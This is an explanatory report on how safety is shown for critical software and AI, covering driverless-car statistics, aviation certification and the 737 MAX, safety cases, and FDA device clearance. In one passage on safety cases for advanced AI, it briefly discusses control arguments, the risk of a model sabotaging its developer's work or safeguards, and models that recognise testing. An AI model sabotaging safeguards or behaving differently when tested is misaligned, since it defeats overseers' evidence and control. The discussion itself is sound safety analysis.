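The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the inputs represent real use and the system stays the same, and all three assumptions are hard to meet with AI.

Trials are not independent when a tester counts near-copies as separate cases. Suppose a tester puts 3,000 cases to a language model in ten wordings each, and the wording never changes the answer. The 30,000 results count as only 3,000, so the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Language models make such variants easy to produce, which makes it more tempting to count them separately, but the tester can fix the problem by collecting more distinct cases.

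Representative inputs are harder to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. For an AI product, that environment can include anything a doctor might type or a camera might see, and small variations matter. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which trivial changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A tester therefore cannot assume that two inputs are equivalent because they look alike. The assumption that test inputs are representative is probably the hardest one for AI to meet, because running more tests on the wrong inputs does not help.

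Strictly speaking, a changed system is a new one, and its count of clean cases starts again at zero. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. If a developer replaces its model every few months, a product maker may never reach 30,000 clean cases on any one version. The hospital can insist on a frozen version, but it then gives up the improvements in later versions.

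### The record of driverless cars

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, over five centuries, to have an 80% chance of showing it. By 2016, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

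Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It drove those miles while running a taxi service, which supports Kalra and Paddock's main point that developers could not gather such evidence before release.

Even these miles do not settle the question about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the required bound. Waymo also reports deaths and serious injuries as a single category, for which the evidence is strong. It counts 55 fewer such crashes than it would expect of human drivers, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The count could rise somewhat, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, but chance cannot explain a gap this large.

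The results for single cities should be read with more caution. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles and reports a 100% reduction. By the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of driving that far without a serious-injury crash.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, which reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample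 was small.

The human baseline is difficult to establish because people often don't report a scrape, while driverless-car companies must report even minor contact that causes damage. For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They classed only 22% of the crashes involving highly automated vehicles as "police-reportable" or "maybe". Waymo instead adjusts the human rate for injury crashes upwards, using an estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

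Other limitations are harder to correct. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the cars in the IIHS study did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The cars also often drove empty, which lowers the number of injuries even if the driving is no safer.

People also disagree about which human drivers to compare the cars with. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called that bar "way too low" in its headline. A passenger might reasonably want to know whether Waymo is safer than a sober taxi driver. Waymo replies that its comparison shows the effect on existing traffic, and that no public data exist on taxi drivers' crashes and mileage. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers on the streets where they operate, but does not show that they are safer than careful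 drivers.

Nobody can make the same comparison between driverless-car companies. Crash counts mean little without mileage, and according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. The IIHS study took its mileage for Waymo's cars from Waymo itself, so an auditor would want to check that figure first.

### Getting more from fewer tests

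Engineers object that the rule of three assumes no prior knowledge of a product. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem argued that vehicle developers always take abundant precautions. In the researcher's view, the realistic question is how much confidence driving adds to what those precautions already justify. The researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

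Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a product practically never fails, and gives a 10% chance to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions. After 30,000 decisions without a failure, the engineer should be 99.4% sure. If the feared failure rate is instead one in 10 million hours, 30,000 hours without a failure should raise the engineer's confidence only from 90% to 90.03%. Prior evidence can therefore usefully supplement testing for moderately rare failures, but a claim about extremely rare ones has to rest almost entirely on it.

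Simulation can supply many more trials. Butler and Finelli found that it helps most with systems that make few decisions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, waiting for one failure at aviation's level of reliability would take over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives a single input a day. Someone still has to check whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than a tenth of a second. A simulator also contains only the hazards its designers thought to include, so even a billion simulated hours without a failure provide no evidence about the hazards they left out.

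Testers can also concentrate on the cases where they expect failures. Suppose that children with kidney disease account for 1% of a hospital's dosing decisions and for nearly all the dangerous ones. After 300 clean decisions about such children, the failure rate among them is at most about 1%, so they add at most 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. This takes a hundredth of the usual number of tests, but it works only if the tester is right about where the danger lies. Littlewood and Strigini warn against treating such tests like an engineer's overload test, where a bridge that holds twice its normal load will also hold the normal load. Software that handles a hard case may still fail on an easy one.

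### Statistical certificates for AI

Levy and Perl propose a certificate that would state an upper limit on an AI system's failure rate. A regulator first sets the acceptable rate and the range of variation that the system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera. A tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick inputs at random and make many slightly altered copies of each.
2. Record how much confidence the system gives to its favourite wrong answer for each copy.
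3. Check whether these values follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
4. Use the tail of the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
5. Average the estimates over all the inputs and add a margin for sampling error.

The proposal's main strength is that the regulator must publicly state an acceptable failure rate before the test, which gives an auditor a definite criterion. The method also needs no access to a model's weights. Levy and Perl call it black-box, but the tester does need the system's confidence scores, which many products do not reveal.

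Fitting a curve to ordinary results and reading its tail is much less convincing for very rare failures, because it is another form of the extrapolation that Butler and Finelli warned about. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of the exact answer on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. When researchers applied it to text with typing errors, the values often did not follow a bell curve, and one estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. That is a good result when failures occur about 5% of the time, but the error is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

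Levy and Perl nevertheless use 10⁻⁹ as the limit in their example of an automatic braking system, for which they report no measured failure rate. They calculate the sampling margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which is very cautious because it makes few assumptions about the data. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, it requires ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. At a million samples a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The certificate is more plausible for less strict limits, and only for inputs within the range the regulator chose.

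Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for the British nuclear industry that would have barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure with about 30,000 failure-free trials, and separate safety equipment has to provide the rest of the protection. A hospital could similarly fit its drug pumps with a fixed maximum dose. If the software recommends a lethal dose once in 10,000 decisions and the pump fails to block one in 1,000 of those doses, a patient receives a lethal dose once in 10 million decisions, provided that the two failures are unrelated. Civil aviation instead certifies software largely by examining how engineers developed it.

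## Evidence from how a system was built: aviation certification and safety cases

An aircraft maker cannot run its flight-control software for 3 billion hours before selling it, but it can show a regulator what the software is supposed to do, how engineers turned that into a program, and who checked each step. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its foreign counterparts accept this kind of evidence for software that hundreds of lives depend on.

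### From a hazard to a line of code

Certification starts with the aircraft rather than the software. Engineers list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail, called "failure conditions", and classify each by its worst effect. The class determines how rare the failure condition must be and how much of DO-178C, aviation's software standard since 2011, the developer has to satisfy. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes five assurance levels that correspond to five classes of hazard.

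| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew near its limits | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
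| No safety effect | None | None | E | 0 |

Regulators derived the strictest limit from accident records. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

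The limit applies to a failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, not to the software. Suppose either of two identical computers can control the aircraft's pitch, and the hardware of each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. But both computers run the same program, so one programming mistake could disable both. Nobody has a credible probability for such a mistake, so engineers leave it out of the calculation and develop the program to level A instead. DO-178C warns against treating a software level as a failure rate.

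Levy and Perl, who proposed the statistical certificate for AI, cite aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit as proof that measurable safety thresholds are possible for very complex systems. That is true of hardware, because engineers can measure the failure rate of each part. But aviation certification never verifies that software meets the limit, so the limit is a weaker precedent for AI than they suggest.

Most of the objectives in DO-178C concern the links between requirements, code and tests. Take a simple requirement: if the nose is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, the software must move the tail surface that pushes the nose down. The developer works through it roughly as follows:

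1. Engineers break the requirement into detailed software requirements, such as the exact angle that counts as too high.
2. Programmers write the code and record which requirement each part of it implements.
3. Testers write tests from the requirements, without relying on the code.
4. Reviewers follow the links in both directions. A requirement with no code is a missing function, and code with no requirement does something nobody asked for.
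5. Testers measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Any code they never reached needs a new test, a new requirement or deletion.

The last step gets stricter as the level rises. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. The requirement above has three conditions, so level A takes four tests: one in which all three are true and the tail surface moves, and three in which a different one of the conditions is false and the surface does not move. For 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, someone other than the author must do the checking.

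An auditor can pick any requirement and follow it to the code and tests, or pick a line of code and find out why it exists. Levy and Perl report that investigators have never attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178. However, backup systems and trained pilots also contributed to that record, and it depends on what counts as a software failure. The four tests above would all pass even if the sensor that measures the angle were broken.

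### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS activated when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The requirement in the example above is a simplified version of MCAS.

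MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

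Boeing's safety assessment classified mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two classes below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this classification relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem quickly, pull back on the control column, correct the stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the broken sensor that would make it move. In a real aircraft, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crew had to interpret several alarms at once.

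Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee. Aviation rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor if it had classified the hazard as catastrophic.

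Boeing also changed MCAS during development. The original version could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. The revised version also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about it.

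Boeing did much of the checking itself. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf, and by late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. This gives the FAA access to expertise it lacks, but the people approving the designs work for the company seeking approval. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. The manuals for pilots flying the MAX did not explain MCAS.

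After the first crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying and reminded pilots of the emergency procedure while Boeing worked on new software. FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. After the second crash, the United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required simulator training.

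Since Congress changed the approval process in December 2020, the FAA may not delegate decisions about a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about such features, and the FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so tracing its code to its requirements would not have revealed the danger. (A related feature did fall short of its specification. A warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Boeing discovered in 2017 and planned to fix later.) The two crashes, which killed 346 people, are therefore consistent with the spotless record that Levy and Perl report for certified software. Airbus had a similar problem in 2008, when a faulty unit on a Qantas A330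 sent false angle readings in a pattern that the designers of the flight-control software had not foreseen. The aircraft pitched down twice, seriously injuring 12 people.

Auditors of any life-critical product need to examine the hazard assessment before the software. A maker of sepsis alarms might classify a missed case as minor because it expects nurses to notice that the patient is ill anyway. An auditor can test that assumption, but should do so on a busy ward, where nurses have other alarms to deal with.

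### Why machine learning breaks the chain

Even with perfect hazard classes, DO-178C's links do not work for machine learning. Engineers can require a neural network to find 99.9% of runways in camera images, but they cannot write down which patterns of pixels make a runway. Training produces thousands or millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. In conventional engineering, designers derive each detailed requirement from a higher one. For AI, the FAA says, "those links are broken", as the lowest-level requirement is the learned algorithm itself.

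Code coverage, the share of the code that tests exercise, also becomes almost meaningless for a neural network. The network is mostly a short program that multiplies and adds numbers, and any image makes the whole program run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage. Full coverage would not reveal, for example, that the network had learned that runways are always dry.

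Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, since similar inputs produce consistent results. They are responding to the view, which people sometimes hold, that randomness causes the difficulty. The FAA makes a related distinction between "learned" AI, which the developer freezes before use, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. An auditor can repeat a test on a frozen network and get the same answer. The FAA treats systems that learn in flight as a research topic.

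In a few cases, engineers can replace the missing links with a mathematical proof. Levy and Perl describe how researchers proved exact safety properties of a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, but say the computation becomes impractical above a few thousand neurons. A proof also covers only the properties that someone thought to state, which was the problem with MCAS.

### Learning assurance

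EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has developed an alternative that it calls learning assurance. It defines this as the planned, systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with disturbances and work on data it has not seen. For the runway detector, the main steps would be:

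1. Define the operating limits, such as daylight, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles.
2. Show that the data cover those conditions and have correct labels, and keep the data for testing separate from the data for training.
3. Record the training in enough detail to trace the delivered model back to the raw data.
4. Measure performance on independent data and put a number on how much worse the model might do on new images.
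5. Show that the model still behaves the same way on the aircraft's small computer as it did on the powerful machines that trained it.
6. Record data in service, for monitoring and for accident investigators.

These steps replace the link between requirement and code with a link between model and data. They also preserve the evidence an auditor would need, such as which images the developer used and when. EASA also wants explanations for engineers who investigate faults and pilots who must decide whether to follow the system's advice.

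Learning assurance is far from aviation's usual standards, as the number in the fourth step illustrates. If the developer tests the detector on 10,000 independent images, the detector's true error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured rate, with 95% confidence, according to Hoeffding's inequality, the conservative formula that Levy and Perl use. The limit for even a "major" failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is per image and the other is per hour, and other equipment can catch a missed runway. But that equipment would clearly have to provide most of the protection.

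The second step has a weakness similar to one seen with the 737 MAX. Developers can check that their data cover every condition on a list, but someone must first decide which conditions belong on it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA makes operating limits central to learning assurance but gives developers no further guidance on how to define them. The paper proposes its own method. EASA has also managed a two-year research project to find concrete ways of showing compliance.

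EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of the agency's objectives. It will therefore initially reject machine learning in components at levels A and B, whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Models that learn from unlabelled data face a stricter limit and may be used only at level D. A maker cannot avoid these limits by arguing that the AI is a small part of a larger system.

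### Where the rules stand

EASA's general rules on AI are still a proposal. In response to the European Union's AI Act, EASA published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works with them (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its next guidance paper, which extends to advanced automation that may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026).

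Manufacturers also need a standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept, as they accept DO-178C. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing one for machine learning under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) said that the first edition would cover only levels C and D, because the committee had not agreed on what to require for levels A and B.

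The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. It agrees with each applicant on the evidence required and records this in an "issue paper". Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used this process for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network's operating limits, training data and test results, and the FAA accepted a method for showing compliance. Collins and the FAA chose an easy case to start with, a level D function whose advice the pilot can reject. The network also replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which could presumably supply the right answer for any test case, whereas a sepsis alarm has no such reference to be tested against.

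Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's more basic objection to ED-324 is that it concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little about the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, including the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. If makers used the same data, these measurements would also make products easier to compare than records of good practice do. Bezzecchi and both colleagues work for manufacturers, and they want the two regulators to agree because certifying everything twice could make the technology too expensive to use.

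On 10 November 2026, the FAA extended SMART, AI software that predicts congestion and helps staff reroute flights, to all 22 US air route traffic control centres. *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two weeks later, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had seen no substantive information proving that SMART had been properly validated. They asked which data the FAA had used and what would happen in an outage. The FAA says that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, which would make a failure less dangerous but does not show whether the software was properly validated.

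### Safety cases in nuclear power and AI

EASA tells developers what to show but mostly leaves open how to show it. In other industries, developers fill that gap with a safety case, a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

The drug pump with a fixed maximum dose is a simple example. The claim that a patient will receive a lethal dose at most once in 10 million decisions depends on three smaller claims: the software rarely recommends such a dose, the pump blocks nearly all of them, and the two failures are unrelated. Tests can support the first two, but the third is more doubtful. If the software and the pump both take the patient's weight from the same record, one typing error could make both fail. An auditor who reads the argument knows to check for shared data, but could not identify this problem from the one-in-10-million figure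 alone.

Companies that run British nuclear sites must write safety cases and keep them up to date as a condition of their licences. The Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses the cases and can withhold its permission. When a safety system depends on software, the regulator expects an argument with two "legs": evidence that the developers followed good practice and recognised standards, and independent examination and testing of the finished product. The FAA's complaint about ED-324 is in effect that it includes too little of the second kind of evidence. Operators also avoid relying on software alone. The Sizewell B power station, for example, has a computer-based shutdown system and a second protection system that uses no software.

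The British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI in 2024. They recommended judging each use by how much harm a failure could cause and how much autonomy the AI has. They also advised designers to surround AI with conventional safeguards, so that the plant stays safe if the AI goes wrong. This approach is close to EASA's position, since it allows AI in the plant but does not let safety depend on it.

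Developers of general-purpose models have started to adopt safety cases. In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that other, trustworthy AI systems judge it safe. The first type is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models become more capable. Developers then have to rely on claims about safeguards or the model's own tendencies, and a model that recognises when it is being tested can undermine the evidence for both.

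Google DeepMind has committed to reviewing safety cases before it releases models that reach certain dangerous levels of ability. In 2025, Anthropic published a similar argument that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging the company's work or its safeguards was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but not with all of the reasoning. A reviewer given only a test score would have had no reasoning to assess. Unlike the British nuclear regulator, METR could not have stopped the model's use if it had disagreed.

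A safety case can also be completed as paperwork without showing that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that work on the safety case had started from the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Over 40% of the hazards had been left "open" and over 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard could have been found, and a sceptical reader could have seen from the document that the work was unfinished.

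### Tailored arguments and fixed checklists

A checklist protects against some of this, because an assessor can see at once which boxes are empty. It also makes applicants easy to compare, since they all answer the same questions. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe an AI certification scheme that they drew from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. Of its 139 objectives, 62 cover human oversight, 36 reliability, 29 transparency, five cybersecurity and two safety, and the other five are general. Each objective comes with suggested ways of meeting it.

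Counting objectives understates the scheme's attention to safety, because reliability and oversight also contribute to safety, the scheme is still growing, and it calls for a separate risk analysis. But comparing totals can mislead a buyer. A product that met every objective except the two on safety would still meet 99% of them. A checklist with 139 questions can also omit the one that matters for a particular product, such as whether a false sensor reading will set off three other alarms at the same time.

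DO-178C has a similar limit as a basis for comparison. If two flight computers both satisfy all 71 objectives at level A, an airline knows that both makers worked to the same standard. It still can't tell which computer is less likely to fail, because nobody can measure their reliability well enough to compare them.

Tailored safety cases are even harder to compare. One maker of sepsis alarms might argue that its product rarely misses a case, and another that nurses check every patient hourly, so a miss does little harm. Both arguments could be sound, but a hospital could not use them to rank the products. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring all makers to answer a few common questions, using the same definition of sepsis and the same test, and letting them decide what else to include. Hospitals could then compare products on the common questions, and makers could still address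 hazards that those questions did not cover.

Comparing the tailored parts can also reveal what they leave out. If one maker identifies a hazard that its rival never mentions, the regulator can ask the rival about it. Boeing had already built another version of MCAS, with two sensors, for a military tanker, the KC-46. Anyone who compared the two designs could have asked why the passenger aircraft used only one.

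## Medical devices: equivalence, approved changes and monitoring in use

To sell most medical devices in the US, the maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. It doesn't have to prove from scratch that the product is safe and effective. The application is called a 510(k), after the section of the law that requires it. Over 96% of AI-enabled devices took this route, according to comments from the American Hospital Association (AHA) that 24x7 covered.

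Some software never undergoes this comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates only some AI applications in health care as medical devices. Hospitals have long bought sepsis alarms that the agency never reviewed.

### What the maker has to show

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most low-risk devices need no application, and makers of the riskiest devices usually have to supply full evidence of safety and effectiveness. The 510(k) mainly serves the class in between. If the maker of Alarm A applied, it would work through four steps:

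1. Choose a predicate, a device that is already legally on the market.
2. Show that Alarm A has the same intended use, such as warning staff of sepsis in adult inpatients.
3. Compare the technology. Alarm A may work differently, but the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
4. Supply evidence, which may include test results, that Alarm A is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

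A maker with no suitable predicate can ask the FDA to create a new category through the De Novo procedure. The FDA did this in April 2024 for Sepsis ImmunoScore, a Prenosis product that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Makers of later sepsis software can name it as their predicate.

The procedure ensures that both products have the same use, but it is much looser about the other conditions for comparable results. The maker of an AI device can often choose the test patients and compare the results with the predicate's published figures, without running both products on the same patients. As with the figures of 0.94 and 0.85, a higher AUROC than the predicate's may reflect only a different definition of sepsis. Clearance, like any pass mark, also doesn't rank the products that receive it.

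### How chains of equivalence drift

A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and so on back to devices sold before the law took effect in 1976. Small losses can add up over this chain of comparisons. Suppose the original sepsis alarm catches 85% of cases, and reviewers accept a successor that catches 2 points fewer because a study of affordable size could not detect the difference. After five such successors, the newest alarm catches 75%, even though each maker honestly showed that its alarm was equivalent to the previous one.

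The best-known chain of equivalence claims is that of the ASR XL, a hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010. DePuy had not needed a clinical trial to sell it. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Surgeons had already stopped using some of those earlier devices because too many of them failed.

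Kadakia and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) found that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. This suggests that a predicate's record is worth checking, but it doesn't prove that the predicates passed on their faults. Some types of device are riskier than others, and a device and its predicate tend to be of the same type.

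Muehlematter and colleagues, in The Lancet Digital Health in 2023, mapped the predicates of AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2019 and 2021, and found that more than a third had a direct predicate with no AI. Whether this change in technology matters depends on the third step above. An alarm that contains a language model could invent a drug allergy, which a formula based on temperature and blood pressure can't do, so there is a good case that the newer alarm raises a different question of safety.

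In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) procedure because a comparison with an older device could not establish safety and effectiveness. The FDA kept the procedure. Its advantage is that the predicate has usually been used on many more patients than any trial of a new device could enrol, and most of that experience remains relevant after a small change. In 2023 the FDA proposed that makers choose predicates with no unresolved safety problems and no design-related recalls, which would keep devices with known faults out of new chains. A reviewer would also have to compare each new alarm with the original to prevent the gradual decline from 85% to 75%.

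### What the public summaries leave out

The FDA publishes a summary of each device it clears, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on these summaries. In a 2021 paper in Nature Medicine, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford examined the summaries of 130 AI devices. The makers reported only retrospective tests, on data collected earlier, for 126 of the devices. They reported no testing at more than one site for 93 and gave no sample size for 59. Among the rest, the median sample size was about 300 patients.

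Later reviews covered more devices and found similar gaps. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) read the summaries of 692 devices and found that 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the test patients and fewer than a fifth gave their ages. In the same year, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues searched for published clinical validation of 521 devices and found none for 226 (43%).

FDA reviewers see much more than the summaries contain, so they may still have a sample size that a summary omits. But a hospital choosing between Alarm A and Alarm B sees only the summaries. Without the patients' age range or the share who had sepsis, it can't tell whether the makers tested their products on patients like its own.

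Recalls give an indirect check on the evidence. In JAMA Health Forum, Lee and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. A recall can be a software correction and does not always take the product off the market. Still, many of the recalled products had no reported clinical validation, and better testing before sale might have caught the early failures.

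### One audit for five countries

A 510(k) covers the product, and the FDA checks the company separately by inspecting its quality system, the procedures it uses to design, make and correct its products. The FDA generally clears a 510(k) without inspecting the manufacturer first. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, and inspectors may now read a company's internal audit reports, which the old rules protected from inspection.

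The Medical Device Single Audit Program, fully operational since 2017, lets a device maker have one audit for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States instead of a separate inspection by each regulator. The maker hires a private auditing organisation that the regulators authorise and supervise. The auditors check compliance with ISO 13485 and each country's additional rules. The three-year cycle starts with a full audit, followed by a shorter visit in each of the next two years and then recertification. Canada requires the audit for most devices. The FDA accepts it in place of routine inspections but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a particular problem.

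The auditors grade each failure from 1 to 5 by the same rules. A failure in a part of the system that directly affects the product, such as complaint handling, starts at 3, or at 4 if auditors found it before. The grade rises by one if the company has no written procedure and by one more if a faulty product reached customers as a result. If the maker of Alarm A has no procedure for complaints about missed sepsis cases, the grade is 4. If the gap also let a faulty version reach hospitals, the grade is 5, and the auditing organisation must tell the regulators within five working days.

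A regulator in Tokyo can therefore read a finding from an audit in California without translating it into another system, which gives regulators a practical way to compare makers. Hospitals get little from this because the regulators don't routinely publish the reports. The audit also doesn't test how many cases Alarm A misses, which is what a hospital would ask first, although the auditor can confirm that the maker investigates every missed case and corrects the cause.

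### Changes approved in advance

The 510(k) suits products that stay the same. A maker must submit a new one before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker decides whether a change could do so and records its reasons. A company that wants to retrain its alarm every year would have to submit a new 510(k) each time, or would be strongly tempted to decide that none was necessary.

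A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA approve future changes along with the original product. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A plan has three parts. The maker of Alarm A might fill them in as follows.

| Part | Example for Alarm A |
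|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain the risk score once a year on newer records of adult inpatients. Move the alert threshold anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80. Add no new patient groups or data sources. |
| Test method | Run the old and new versions on 2,000 sepsis cases that neither saw in training, and on a sample of other patients. Release the new version only if the 95% interval excludes a loss of more than 2 points in sensitivity and false alarms do not increase. |
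| Impact assessment | List the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined. For example, retraining could make the alarm worse for patients on dialysis, so the test reports their results separately. |

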